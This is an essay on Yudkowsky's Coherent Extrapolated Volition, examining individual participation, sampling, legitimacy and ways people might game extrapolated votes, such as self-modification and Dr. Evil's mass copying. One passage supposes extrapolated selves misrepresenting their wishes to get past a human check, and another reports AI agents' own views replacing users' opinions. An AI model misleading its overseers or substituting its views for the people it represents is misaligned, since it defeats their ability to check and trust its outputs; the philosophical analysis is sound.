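# Individual participation in an AI's extrapolation of collective volition, and the problem of gamed votes

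## Collective volition and the extrapolated vote

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal designers should give an AI far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) while working at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wish to be, but only where those improved wishes agree. The programmers would have no more say than anyone else.

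Part of the aim of collective volition was to prevent conflict. Programmers who wrote their own moral principles into the AI would be imposing them on everybody, they might have the principles wrong, and other people would have good reason to fight them for control. Including everyone's wishes leaves less to fight over, but it also makes everyone something like a voter, and voters can cheat. At the end of the essay, Yudkowsky refers to his "extrapolated vote", meaning what his own extrapolated wishes would contribute to the collective result. The AI works out this vote from what it knows about the person, so nobody actually casts one. In the last paragraph, Yudkowsky asks whether people should take part in the result as individuals and whether they could then game it, but he leaves both questions open.

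### Volition, and how far to trust it

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision. Fred's volition, which is what he would want given better knowledge and reflection, is box B. Extrapolation means working out a person's volition from facts about their present mind, statements or behaviour. In Fred's case, this only requires working out which box he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was.

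Other cases require more extrapolation. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and he would write different code in different possible futures. But it is easy to see that Fred does not want anyone to build a machine that fills the solar system with paperclips, even if he has never seen a paperclip.

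Yudkowsky offers some measures of how shaky an extrapolation is, though he admits they are ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain indignantly if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. Giving Fred box B involves little distance, because he would agree as soon as he heard the facts.

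As an example of medium distance, suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. His real motive is hatred of Steve, but he believes hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky excludes the killing from Fred's volition, though it might take a lot of argument to persuade Fred. At long distance, the present person finds the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky's example is a distant future self who values cheesecake enormously for reasons no one alive could understand.

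Yudkowsky thinks that someone extrapolating a friend's wishes should stop where the friend would stop agreeing, because people predict each other badly and enjoy meddling too much. An AI that acts on medium-distance volitions goes well past that limit. He replies that machines are not humans and call for different precautions, but this reply is brief given how serious the worry is. Someone whose extrapolated vote contradicts what they say today has, so far, no obvious way to object.

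### The definition and its later history

The 2004 definition combines several conditions. "Knew more" covers cases like the two boxes. "Thought faster" covers conclusions a person would reach with more time or brainpower. For example, someone building an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks to reach a banana would, after another week's thought, see and prefer a far simpler one. "Were more the people we wished we were" covers cases like Fred and Steve, where a person's wish to be better counts against some of their desires. Yudkowsky includes "had grown up farther together" because he does not want the wishes people would form alone in a padded cell. Real people argue with and influence one another, and some of their niceness comes from that.

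The AI should leave options open where humanity's possible futures diverge, and it should act only on coherent wishes, meaning those on which many people's volitions strongly agree and which no strong disagreement counters. A bare majority is not enough for coherence, and a strong minority can block a lukewarm majority. The word "coherence" misleads people. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, reproduces a remark in which Yudkowsky explains that he is telling the AI to act only on the parts of extrapolated wishes that cohere, not predicting that the wishes will cohere.

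Under the remaining conditions, the procedure should count only those desires that a person would want counted, and it should be able to rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky uses the term "dynamic" for any procedure that takes in facts about people and returns their volition. The programmers write the initial dynamic, and its main job is to find out what humanity would want in its place. That might be a better extrapolation procedure, a constitution, a legislature, or no AI of this kind.

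This is also why he starts from a collective volition instead of having the AI grant each person their own. Granting separate wishes requires rules about who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another, and the programmers' first guess at those rules would be permanent. A collective can vote to switch to an individual arrangement, but separate individuals would have no procedure for switching back. The design also gives people more reason to cheat, because votes in the first round can decide the rules of every later round.

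Yudkowsky declared the essay obsolete in its own text. Two days after writing it, he noticed that he had conflated CEV as a first procedure with CEV as a permanent system to live under, and he moved most of his rules about how much agreement the AI needs into the second category. He warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005, but he kept it in altered form. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page to which he added a note in 2023, the extrapolated people know everything the AI knows, consider all the arguments at the AI's speed, know themselves perfectly and have better self-control. The page's short definition has no clause about growing up together. The page also adds a check on the result by the people who contributed to the project, and it warns against trying CEV with a first AI. It recommends first building a more limited AI to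 deal with the immediate danger, and presents CEV as a target that everyone in a project might accept for the second AI.

Nobody has built such a procedure. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, objects that CEV cannot define its target without a solution to the whole extrapolation problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. The closest thing in a developer's own documents comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It writes that if no universal ethics binds all rational agents, it wants Claude to be good by the standard of the "basin of consensus" that might emerge from the endorsed growth of humanity's moral traditions. Anthropic gives no method for computing that consensus, and it refers to traditions rather than the persons in Yudkowsky's proposal.

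Many people now also use "CEV" for the idealised wishes of a single person, though questions about votes arise only for the collective version. Habryka (2026) uses it this way in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, arguing that even a dictator's reflective wishes would probably produce a decent future. Habryka still thinks broad representation in a CEV process is important, partly so that nobody has reason to race for sole control.

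### The last paragraph of the 2004 essay

In answer to a question about how accurate and detailed the extrapolation has to be, Yudkowsky says he thinks it could be fairly rough if humanity wants only emergency help, since the AI could then aim at a statistical aggregate of the population. He leaves open whether the extrapolation will be detailed enough for "something like individual volitions voting" to emerge from it. He thinks he would enjoy knowing that it "took into account my details and choices as an individual", but he does not want to understand the process in a way that tempts him to "manipulate my extrapolated vote to childishly chosen ends". A role for his personal choices would lend "a sense of meaning and participation", though he guesses that CEV can work without it.

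That makes three separate claims, and they need different kinds of support.

The claim about meaning concerns how people would feel, and Yudkowsky offers only his own case as evidence. He wants to know that his choices played a role, so a procedure that faithfully used everybody's choices but never told them would give him none of the satisfaction he describes.

Yudkowsky's condition on the design is that people not understand the procedure in a way that tempts them to manipulate it, rather than that manipulation be impossible. A seriously flawed procedure might meet this condition because nobody has noticed the flaw, while a perfectly secure one might fail it because thousands of people wrongly believe they have found a trick and rearrange their lives around it. The word "childishly" reflects his worry about ordinary people, himself included, whose present selves are too short-sighted to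 be trusted with influence over the far future.

Yudkowsky labels the claim that participation is unnecessary as a guess. Whether it is true depends on what it means for CEV to "work". If the AI only has to arrive at the right answer, it may well not need individual detail, but this is much less clear if people must also be able to accept the answer as theirs.

The first two claims are in tension. Taking part is meaningful to people only if they know their choices count, but knowing this also tempts them to game the vote. Designers could avoid this problem by dropping individual participation, but only if Yudkowsky's guess is right.

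### Participation and gaming

"Taking part" can mean several things. In the weakest sense, a person is counted if they belong to the extrapolation base, the set of people, fixed at some date, whose volitions the AI extrapolates. In a stronger sense, a person has influence if changing or removing them would change the result. (Yudkowsky instead uses "influence" for the pressure that the AI exerts on the world.) A person has voice if they can knowingly express a view to the procedure, whether or not doing so changes anything.

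A person can be counted, have a voice or have influence without having the other two. On Arbital, Yudkowsky includes young children and uncontacted tribes in the extrapolation base, so they are counted but have no voice. A woman who shares all her wishes with a hundred million others is counted, yet the result might be the same without her. Someone who fills in a consultation form that nobody reads has a voice but no influence. Even a bird can have influence. Yudkowsky remarks that one chirping at the programmers' window might alter the destiny of the human species.

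In his closing paragraph, Yudkowsky asks that people be counted, have some influence, and know that they have it, but not that they have a voice. He mentions both "details" and "choices", and choices are easier to exploit. Most details of a life are already settled by the time the AI looks, but people can still make choices to influence the vote. Present choices also have some bearing on the outcome. Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky gives momentary whims some weight in a person's volition, and he expects direct votes to take over gradually as people become wise enough to cast them.

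Gaming means acting to shift the result by making one's extrapolated vote depart from one's real volition or count for more than its share. This definition requires a purpose as well as an effect, so it excludes much ordinary behaviour. A man who thinks hard about cattle and stops wanting to eat them may change his extrapolated vote, but his view of what he wants has changed with it, and he wasn't trying to change the result. A campaigner who openly wins her neighbours over with arguments they would still accept on reflection isn't gaming either. The clause about growing up together invites that sort of influence. Persuasion becomes suspect when it works by means other than such arguments. LessWrong's companion page on extrapolated volition as a moral theory distinguishes valid arguments from things that merely change minds, such as a rotating spiral pattern that hacks the viewer's brain.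 A campaigner who used the spiral would be tampering with other people's votes.

There are at least five ways to game such a procedure. People could lie about what they want, if the AI relies on what they tell it. If it relies on what they do, they could live for a year, say, as if they cared about some cause. They could use drugs or training to give themselves a desire that even a perfect brain scan would find. They could copy their minds or otherwise add like-minded people to the base before its cut-off date. Finally, the extrapolated selves could misrepresent their wishes to get a better bargain.

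Changing oneself is a difficult case for the definition because the planted desire is real. A thought experiment on LessWrong involves a pill that makes you want to kill people. On the theory described there, the pill would not make killing right for you, but would produce a later self who wants something other than what is right. By the same reasoning, a person who takes a pill to swing the result has moved their vote away from their real volition. The theory explains why this is cheating but gives the AI no way to detect it, because a procedure that reads brains on Tuesday will find a sincere new desire in someone who took the pill on Monday.

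The extrapolated selves might also act strategically. If they know everything the AI knows, they know that someone will check the collective result and may reject it, so they might moderate their wishes to get past the check. Arbital proposes that whenever an extrapolated person worries about the check, the AI should delete the worry and extrapolate that person again without it. The living person in such a case has not lied or taken any pills, and may never find out that a better-informed version of them was bargaining.

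## Whether individuals need to take part at all

Yudkowsky's guess that CEV can work without individual participation is hard to judge without knowing what participation would be needed for. It might be needed to produce any answer, to produce the correct one, to give the procedure the right to act on that answer, or to get people to accept it. Participation could be necessary for some of these purposes and not others. For example, a good opinion poll can forecast an election almost perfectly without everyone voting, but nobody would let the pollster appoint the government based on that forecast.

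### Producing an answer

In the essay's questions and answers, Yudkowsky describes extrapolation as modelling each individual mind through up to fifty more years of growing up, but this only defines what the AI should approximate. The target is the volition of a population, and most of the fine detail in individual minds may not affect it. That detail may only add spread, or it may fail to cohere with anyone else's wishes and so drop out. Similarly, a life insurer can predict quite well how many of its customers will die this year without knowing which ones.

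There is also a moral reason to keep the models rough. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be a person, and avoiding this could limit how well the AI can predict any individual. Yudkowsky thinks the AI might still predict some wishes of the whole planet much more reliably. For instance, it might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show that between 78% and 82% of people agree on some proposition. He suggests that such predictions might be enough to write the procedure that comes next.

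Pollsters get that kind of precision from small samples. The number of people they need is roughly

n = z² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the share of people who agree, m is the margin of error, and z depends on the level of confidence (it is 2.576 for 99%). With a share of 0.8 and a margin of 0.02, the formula gives about 2,650 randomly chosen people. The size of the population hardly matters, so 2,650 people would do as well for eight billion as for eighty million. Yudkowsky does not actually propose taking a sample, and his 99% has to cover the AI's uncertainty about people's minds too. But the arithmetic shows how few people such a forecast would require if the AI extrapolated each of them correctly.

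That "if" matters more than the sample size. Suppose 80% of people support a proposal and the AI misreads one person in ten, at random and with no bias towards either side. The errors don't cancel out, because there are four times as many supporters to misread as opponents. The AI wrongly counts 8% of the population as opponents and only 2% as supporters, so it reports 74% support. A larger sample would only make the 74% estimate more precise. If the designers knew the error rate, they could correct for it, though they would need about 5,000 people for the same margin of error. Pollsters can find their error rate by comparing predictions with what people say or do, but nobody can compare a person's extrapolated vote with that person's real volition.

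Current predictions have a similar fault. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) tested AI stand-ins for survey respondents and found that the model's estimates for every political group were skewed towards an even split. The estimates were 6.6 points off overall and between 10 and 14 points off within the groups. Yudkowsky worries that a ban on sentient simulations might create systematic biases, but he leaves the problem for later.

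So an AI might not need any particular person to produce an answer. But with a sample of 2,650, each person alive would have about a one in three million chance of being included. Nothing about the people outside the sample would affect the result, so it is hard to see how they could have taken part.

Political theorists have defended random selection in politics. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices by lot, and modern citizens' assemblies bring together randomly selected people to discuss an issue and make recommendations. According to *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026), people often regard these recommendations as more legitimate than those of ordinary legislatures. Defenders of selection by lot, such as Hélène Landemore, point out that everyone has the same chance of serving. Another argument is that the people selected resemble the whole population, so they will probably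 decide as it would if it had the time. Both arguments apply to a random sample for CEV.

Cristina Lafont objects that everyone outside an assembly must defer blindly to its members, who may have changed their minds during the discussions and no longer think like the public. This is a much bigger problem for CEV, because the extrapolated members would have changed far more than anyone does over a few weekends of discussion. Members of an assembly also know they are serving and can explain themselves to their neighbours. A country can hold a new assembly every year, so people who miss out once may get another chance, whereas the first round of CEV happens only once.

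Unlike the Athenians, an AI could build a crude model of each of the eight billion people and add up the results. This would work equally well for Yudkowsky's forecast, and it would count everyone. For a very powerful AI, it might take little computing power, and Yudkowsky remarks that the extrapolation might be extremely detailed even if it doesn't need to be. So even if CEV could work without most people, that is only a weak reason to leave them out.

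### Getting the answer right

A forecast that 80% of people agree does not measure how strongly the others object. Intensity matters in CEV, and a small sample is likely to miss intense wishes that few people share. For example, a religious community of 800,000 people might regard some popular emergency measure as a desecration. They would make up one in 10,000 of the people alive, so a random sample of 2,650 people would have about a 77% chance of including none of them. To have a 99% chance of including at least one, the AI would need a sample of about 46,000.

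The community is probably too small to block the measure even in a full count. But everyone else might willingly make an exception for the community if they knew about the problem, and CEV is supposed to reflect what people would want if they knew more. The AI could learn about a well-known religion from books without extrapolating any of its members. It could also sample small groups more heavily, as pollsters do, but somebody would have to decide which groups to look for, and some minorities have no name, and their members have never met, because they share only a wish that nobody has asked them about.

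Averages lose information even when they include everyone. If half the people in a building want it at 16 degrees and the other half want 24, setting it to 20 may please nobody. Yudkowsky concedes that a solution for the statistical aggregate may not be the best decision for any individual, or even the best vote of any real adult. He can accept this because he has only emergency help in mind. Even if people later lived under CEV, he thinks it should choose a small set of background rules rather than optimise every detail of their lives. An AI needs to know far less about individuals to stop a plague than to choose their careers.

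Some facts are known only to the person concerned. A man may refuse a treatment because of a promise to his dead brother that he has never mentioned to anyone. An average of many people's preferences would not include that promise, though a detailed scan of his brain might reveal it. But an AI could respect the promise without ever learning about it, by letting people refuse the treatment. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued similarly in 1945 that markets let people act on what they know about their own circumstances without first reporting it to a central planner. The extrapolation therefore needs to capture less of what individuals know, provided the AI leaves them free to use that knowledge later in their own choices.

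Samantha Atkins, one of the questioners in the essay, suggests that a rare individual's vision might be a much better goal than the collective one, and might be what most people would want once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky answers that extrapolation is meant to find what people would want if they were that wise. Choosing the wisest people in advance would require a definition of wisdom, and programmers who supplied their own would be "taking over the world by proxy". He also asks why programmers shouldn't extrapolate everyone if even the best people need extrapolating.

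That is a good reply to the idea of an elite, but it also counts against a small sample. The 2004 definition asks what people would want if they had grown up farther together, and some people influence those around them far more than others do. A random sample of 2,650 people from the twentieth century would almost certainly have left out Gandhi and Martin Luther King, Yudkowsky's examples of people whose wishes could bring others together. An AI might not need them if it could work out their arguments for itself. If it couldn't, it would extrapolate a society without some of the people who would have changed it.

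A little evidence suggests that when software submits opinions for people without first asking them about the topic, those opinions are more alike. Low and colleagues run Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes, which it can use to join discussions and submit opinions on its own. Users can also direct it to a particular discussion, in which case it interviews them about that topic first. The team measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical in content. Opinions that agents wrote on their own scored 0.745 on average, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on a fresh interview. In the worst case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase about technical safety governance. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive.

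This suggests that the model's own views were replacing the user's. But the comparison includes only 33 opinions from fresh interviews, and people who volunteer for an interview may have more unusual views. Varied opinions also aren't necessarily accurate. The errors may also be larger for some groups than for others. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that AI copies of people tended to be more accurate for those with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. If CEV had the same flaw, everyone might have one extrapolated vote, but the vote of a poor person with radical politics would be less likely to match what they wanted.

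Bill Hibbard, another early writer on AI safety, wanted people to remain involved for a different reason. *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) proposes that the AI learn from human happiness and unhappiness through continuing interaction with humanity, instead of computing a "final" collective volition in advance. People could then show the AI its mistakes by reacting to them. Calling the volition "final" is unfair to Yudkowsky, whose procedure can replace itself and who expects direct voting to take over. But Hibbard is right that living people could not react to the first result before the AI had computed it, so until then the AI would have to rely on its own predictions of how they would react.

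### Having the right to act

Some philosophers would ask only that the AI get everything right. Richard Arneson, for example, argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, and that the best form of government is whichever produces the best results over time. On this view, people's participation in CEV matters only if it improves the outcome.

Thomas Christiano disagrees. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that people disagree about justice and tend to see it from the standpoint of their own interests. When one group's judgement settles the law for everybody, the others therefore have reason to fear that their interests will count for less, however fair the group means to be. He concludes that institutions must treat people as equals in a way that they can see for themselves, and that giving everyone an equal say does this. CEV might weigh everyone's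 volition equally, but ordinary people couldn't see that it had and would have to take the programmers' word for it.

Niko Kolodny objects to unequal political power because it places some people above others, and he thinks democracy avoids this by giving everyone an equal opportunity to influence decisions. An extrapolated vote isn't an opportunity that a person can use or decline, because the AI works it out whatever the person does. Giving these votes equal weight therefore falls short of what Kolodny asks for.

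A defender of CEV could answer that if no human controls the result, nobody is above anybody else. Nobody controls the weather, for example, and it doesn't make people feel subordinate to one another. I think this would be the best defence if the procedure had no authors, but the programmers have to choose how it works.

Yudkowsky admits that the programmers' choices will make huge differences, and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." However modest they are, the programmers have a chance to influence the outcome that nobody else has.

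Yudkowsky might reply that he never claimed any authority for CEV, since he writes that it has no moral authority and that he wouldn't be obliged to change his opinions if it disagreed with him. He sees it as first aid for a civilisation in danger, and a paramedic doesn't need consent to treat someone who is unconscious. This is persuasive if the AI is only preventing a catastrophe. It is less persuasive when the first round also writes the system that comes next, because an emergency doesn't entitle a paramedic to make lasting decisions on the patient's behalf.

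In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who worked on the open-source AI project OpenCog, proposed a version in which people have to recognise the result as partly their own. Goertzel had earlier suggested looking for a compact and consistent set of values close to those humanity already holds. Readers took this to mean an average, so he and Pitt renamed it "coherent blended volition". A blend combines the most essential elements of different views into a new whole. For it to be broadly acceptable, the people whose views go into it must agree that it includes enough of what is essential to them.

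Goertzel and Pitt illustrate the difference from CEV with Bob Jones, who often strongly wants to kill all Martians but deeply wants to be nonviolent. CEV would leave out the killing for the same reason it would leave out Fred's plan to kill Steve. Goertzel's earlier version would leave it out because few other people share Bob's desire and it fits badly with the rest of humanity's values. In a blend, Bob and people who disagree with him would have to work the matter out. This is modeled on a method that helped end apartheid peacefully in South Africa, in which opponents explored possible futures together in great detail. Goertzel and Pitt hope that better internet tools, perhaps with an AI as moderator, could spread such conversations around the world. They think such tools would be easier to build than software that extrapolates volitions.

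The proposal comes much closer to satisfying Christiano and Kolodny, because living people would take part and could judge the result for themselves. But they would judge it with their present knowledge and prejudices, which CEV was supposed to improve on. Anyone whose agreement is needed could also demand more by exaggerating what is essential to them. The method has worked with small groups, but a blend for humanity would need billions of people to agree. Goertzel and Pitt themselves doubt that many people have the time or desire to decide every detail of public policy. They suggest that an AI could handle routine decisions using profiles of people's beliefs, as long as individuals could always step in on contentious ones.

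### Getting people to accept it

Nobody has tested how people would react to anything very like CEV, but psychologists have spent decades studying whether people accept decisions more readily when they have had a chance to speak. In a well-known experiment published in 1990, E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave 179 undergraduates a task and set them a goal for how much to do. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, others only afterwards, and the rest had no say. The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest. Those who spoke afterwards, too late to change anything, still rated it as fairer than those who had no say did. A feeling of control explained some, but not all, of the benefit of speaking.

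Later studies support the basic effect but disagree about its cause. *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-makers* (Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska, 2017) reports an economic experiment in which people were kinder to someone in authority if they had been able to state an opinion before the decision, whatever the decision was. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* offers another explanation, that having a say makes people think they will get what they want. If that is the main reason they like having a say, the benefit may not last after repeated disappointments. Experiments in which people comment on their own budgets have also given mixed results.

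*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to an extrapolated vote. In it, 181 American crowdworkers voted on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. About half, chosen separately, saw a chart that placed each interviewee by how strongly an AI predicted they would support the proposal. These participants could click on people in the chart to hear recordings from their interviews, and interviewees could dispute their own placement. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

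The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but had no significant effect on their trust in the decision. Seeing the chart raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Among people who had also done the interview, the chart raised trust by an estimated 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If so, asking people for their views could make an unwelcome result harder to accept. But the chart combined predictions with real people's voices and stories, so the experiment can't show that the predictions themselves increased trust.

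Surveys suggest that people would rather have AI help them than replace them. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy. While 49.7% preferred to decide for themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues, only 3.7% preferred to have an AI make community decisions for them. About 27% would let an AI represent their arguments, and 9.5% would let one attend a meeting in their place. In the question most relevant to CEV, respondents had to assume that AI makes more accurate decisions than humans, and 65.8% still said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under.

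The participants were mostly young, urban internet users, so these figures don't represent the world's population. CIP also didn't ask about an AI that acts on people's own improved wishes, which some participants might see differently. Still, the last result suggests that accuracy alone may not win people over.

People are more comfortable delegating small tasks. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), crowdworkers tried AI copies of themselves that recommended answers to research questions. About 61% said the recommendations often matched their own choices, and 70.5% liked having tasks automated, but many wanted more transparency about their data, and one participant doubted whether the software could "truly represent me". For public debate, however, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) describe an "AI penalty" in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, where people were less willing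 to join a discussion if AI helped to run it.

The argument for delegation is that people already let others decide for them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* points out that representative democracy exists because not everybody can be present for every decision, and suggests that software could know a voter's preferences as well as the voter does. But voters choose their representatives and can vote them out at the next election. Under CEV as Yudkowsky describes it, people would neither choose nor remove the extrapolated selves who speak for them.

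### Whether an apparent say would be enough

If having a say makes people more willing to accept a decision, designers might be tempted to provide only the appearance of one. The experiment by Fulay and colleagues suggests that this could work, at least for an hour. The researchers arranged for every participant to lose and chose the profiles on the chart so that the average prediction matched the announced result. The votes changed nothing, yet people who saw the chart trusted the outcome more. Some suspected that the percentages were fake, and one of them was reassured by hearing their own recorded voice. The recording proved that real interviews had gone into the chart, but not that the votes had been counted honestly.

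Yudkowsky asked to *know* that he had taken part, and a convincing lie could give him only the feeling of it, since nobody can know something that is false. Someone who cared only about the feeling might accept the lie, but would depend on never finding out. That is a poor basis for a system meant to help humanity grow wiser, since wiser people would be better at spotting the lie. The procedure is also meant to act on what people would want if they knew more, and many would presumably not want it to deceive them.

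Designers could instead have the AI invite comments and tell people plainly that the comments would have no effect. In the 1990 experiment, speaking after the decision made the procedure seem fairer even though what people said could not change the goal. Inviting comments might likewise make the AI's result easier to accept, but it would not give anyone's choices a role.

If the AI built a crude model of every living person, it could truthfully tell each of them that their details and choices had gone into the calculation, although the result would almost certainly have been the same without them. Many people find it worthwhile to vote in national elections, where a single vote is also very unlikely to change the result. But in the survey by CIP, 48.7% said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything.

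## Choosing who is counted and what is read from each person

In 2010 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, told a story about a man who tries to control the outcome of CEV by copying himself. In 2045, Dr. Evil is losing the race to build the first superhuman AI, and he can't catch up before his rivals run CEV in a week. CEV is supposed to give every human equal weight, so his single extrapolated vote among eight billion would have almost no effect. But he can scan his brain and store it as software, so he sets out to make a trillion copies of himself, enough to outvote everyone else.

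Dr. Evil has enough storage for only a few hundred scans. But near-identical files compress well, so a trillion copies of one mind take up little more room than a single copy. He worries that the AI will treat identical copies as one person, so he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The archive just fits in his storage.

If there are eight billion other people, their share of the total weight is

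8 billion / (8 billion + 1,000 billion) ≈ 0.8%

and Dr. Evil has the other 99.2%. He would have had a majority with slightly more than eight billion copies, and he never needs to run any of them.

He might still fail, because the AI acts only on wishes that cohere. If each copy wants to rule the world personally, the copies have a trillion rival wishes and no agreement, while the other 0.8% might agree on a great deal. But if Dr. Evil wants some Dr. Evil to rule and doesn't care which, or wants to destroy the world, the copies agree perfectly. Reflection might reform him, but designers could hardly rely on that.

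Someone could also dominate the vote without intending to. A scientist who has never heard of CEV might split himself into a trillion copies so that each can test a different hypothesis, planning to merge them afterwards. If the count takes place before they merge, he will have 99% of the vote.

### Repairing the count

An earlier cut-off date would stop Dr. Evil. If the AI counts only people who were alive in 2000, it won't count the copies he makes in 2045. But 2000 is hard to defend over 1900 or 1950. Africans were about 8% of humanity in 1900 and 13% in 2000, and are nearly 19% now. Europeans have gone from about a quarter in 1900 to less than a tenth now. Every date favours some groups over others, and people whose group grew after the cut-off could ask why earlier growth was more legitimate. By 2045, a cut-off in 2000 would also exclude most of the people alive. A date just before anyone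 could copy a mind would exclude far fewer, and seems the easiest to defend.

Dr. Evil could also kill everyone who disagrees with him, which requires no copying. A cut-off date in the past would keep his victims on the list, but the AI would have to extrapolate their volition from whatever records they left.

Another fix is to count similar minds as one, or to weight each mind by how much it differs from the others. The trillion copies would then have little more than one vote between them. But a close religious community whose members think alike would also lose most of its weight, while people with severe and unusual delusions would gain a lot. Everyone would have a reason to make their own mind more unusual. This is also an odd rule for CEV, which is meant to find wishes that many people share.

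Votes would be better assigned by origin than by resemblance. Each birth would bring one vote, and anyone who copied himself would divide his vote among the copies. Two monks who think alike would keep a vote each, while each copy of Dr. Evil would get about a trillionth of a vote. This works for Dai's story because the copies are less than a week old, but it would be unjust to copies who had lived separately for fifty years. The rule also has to distinguish copying from having children. Dr. Evil might grow clones in artificial wombs, and a rule against births that involve technology would exclude the more than ten million people conceived through IVF.

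Weighting minds by how much distinct experience they have had works surprisingly well against Dr. Evil. If each of his trillion copies has one second of unique experience, together they have about 31,700 years, the combined age of 960 people with an average age of 33. His share would fall from 99% to about a hundred-thousandth of one percent. But an eighty-year-old would count for ten times as much as an eight-year-old, and a newborn for almost nothing. Weighting by computing time, or by the computing time a mind can expect in future, would instead favour whoever could afford the most hardware.

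A more radical proposal is to extrapolate every possible human mind, whether or not it exists. Dr. Evil would gain nothing by making copies of himself, because those copies were already possible. This is less strange than it sounds, because the copies hardly exist as separate people. If he made a trillion of them, a 40-bit label would be enough to tell each one from the rest, and all the labels would fit in five terabytes, on an ordinary hard drive. But the AI would need a definition of "human" that separated human minds from all other possible minds. Designers could choose a prototype and include everything sufficiently like it, but choosing the prototype would amount to choosing the result. Even the average of all existing minds would not be a neutral prototype, because Dr. Evil could make enough copies of himself to bring the average close to his own mind.

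Designers could also run the procedure in secret, so that nobody knew when to make copies. This wouldn't stop someone who had made them early. It would also look terrible, because the public would learn afterwards that a small group had secretly decided humanity's future for fear that someone would game the vote.

Finally, designers could extrapolate a few moral philosophers and ask them only how to weigh everybody else. Judging what is fair is much easier than writing down everything humanity cares about. But someone has to choose the philosophers, and if they can make exceptions they can change the result. Asking everyone how to weigh people would not avoid this problem, because the copies would vote on that too.

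The same circularity limits a safeguard in the 2004 essay. Yudkowsky would start with the billions of people who exist today and let them decide whether to extend citizenship to others, such as chimpanzees, in the next round. If the people counted first care about someone who was wrongly left out, they can correct the omission, but the safeguard doesn't help if Dr. Evil has already won the first count.

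### The case for everyone now alive

On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that "the people who are still alive" is the natural group to count because it is a Schelling point. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a station might both go to the big clock.

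Yudkowsky considers several larger groups, including all mammals. Designers who included all mammals might be wrong to do so, and could not easily undo it. If leaving them out is the mistake, humans who would care about animals on reflection can still vote to protect them. Extrapolated animals might also want something dreadful, such as a world where they are god-emperors ruling over other, suffering animals. Yudkowsky admits that both arguments would equally justify counting only the people who work on the project. He draws the line around humanity for a political reason. Other mammals don't sponsor the project, allow it to go ahead, or get angry at people who try to take over the world.

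He treats the dead similarly. The physicist Leo Szilard had a human mind and contributed to human civilisation, so the living may decide it would be fair to include him, but Szilard can't object if they don't.

But babies and uncontacted tribes can't rebuke anyone either, and Yudkowsky includes them. He says that ignoring powerless people who are alive seems worse than ignoring the dead, that they will live in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. These reasons are sensible, but they don't pick out living humans very well. Children born next year will also live in that future, and dogs have owners who might take offence, so the case for counting only living humans rests mostly on the simplicity of the boundary.

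Yudkowsky gives another argument for including everybody in the 2004 essay. He will listen to advice about whose wishes to count, but he first deletes the adviser's own name, and nobody else has any reason to recommend Dennis, who thinks he should own the world. He also imagines careful al-Qaeda programmers asking themselves what they would tell an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. They couldn't persuade him to count only Muslims, so they would tell him to count the whole world. Yudkowsky concludes that they should follow the same advice.

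This rules out Dennis's proposal, but not general rules that happen to suit the people who propose them. A comment on the Arbital page lists several. Alice wants equal weight for everyone alive. Bob wants equal weight for every creature that the AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their current influence. An old-fashioned Dennis would count everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count future generations. None of these rules contains a name to delete. The commenter doubts that any of them is a strong Schelling point, and is certain that none is strong enough to stop people from arguing for another.

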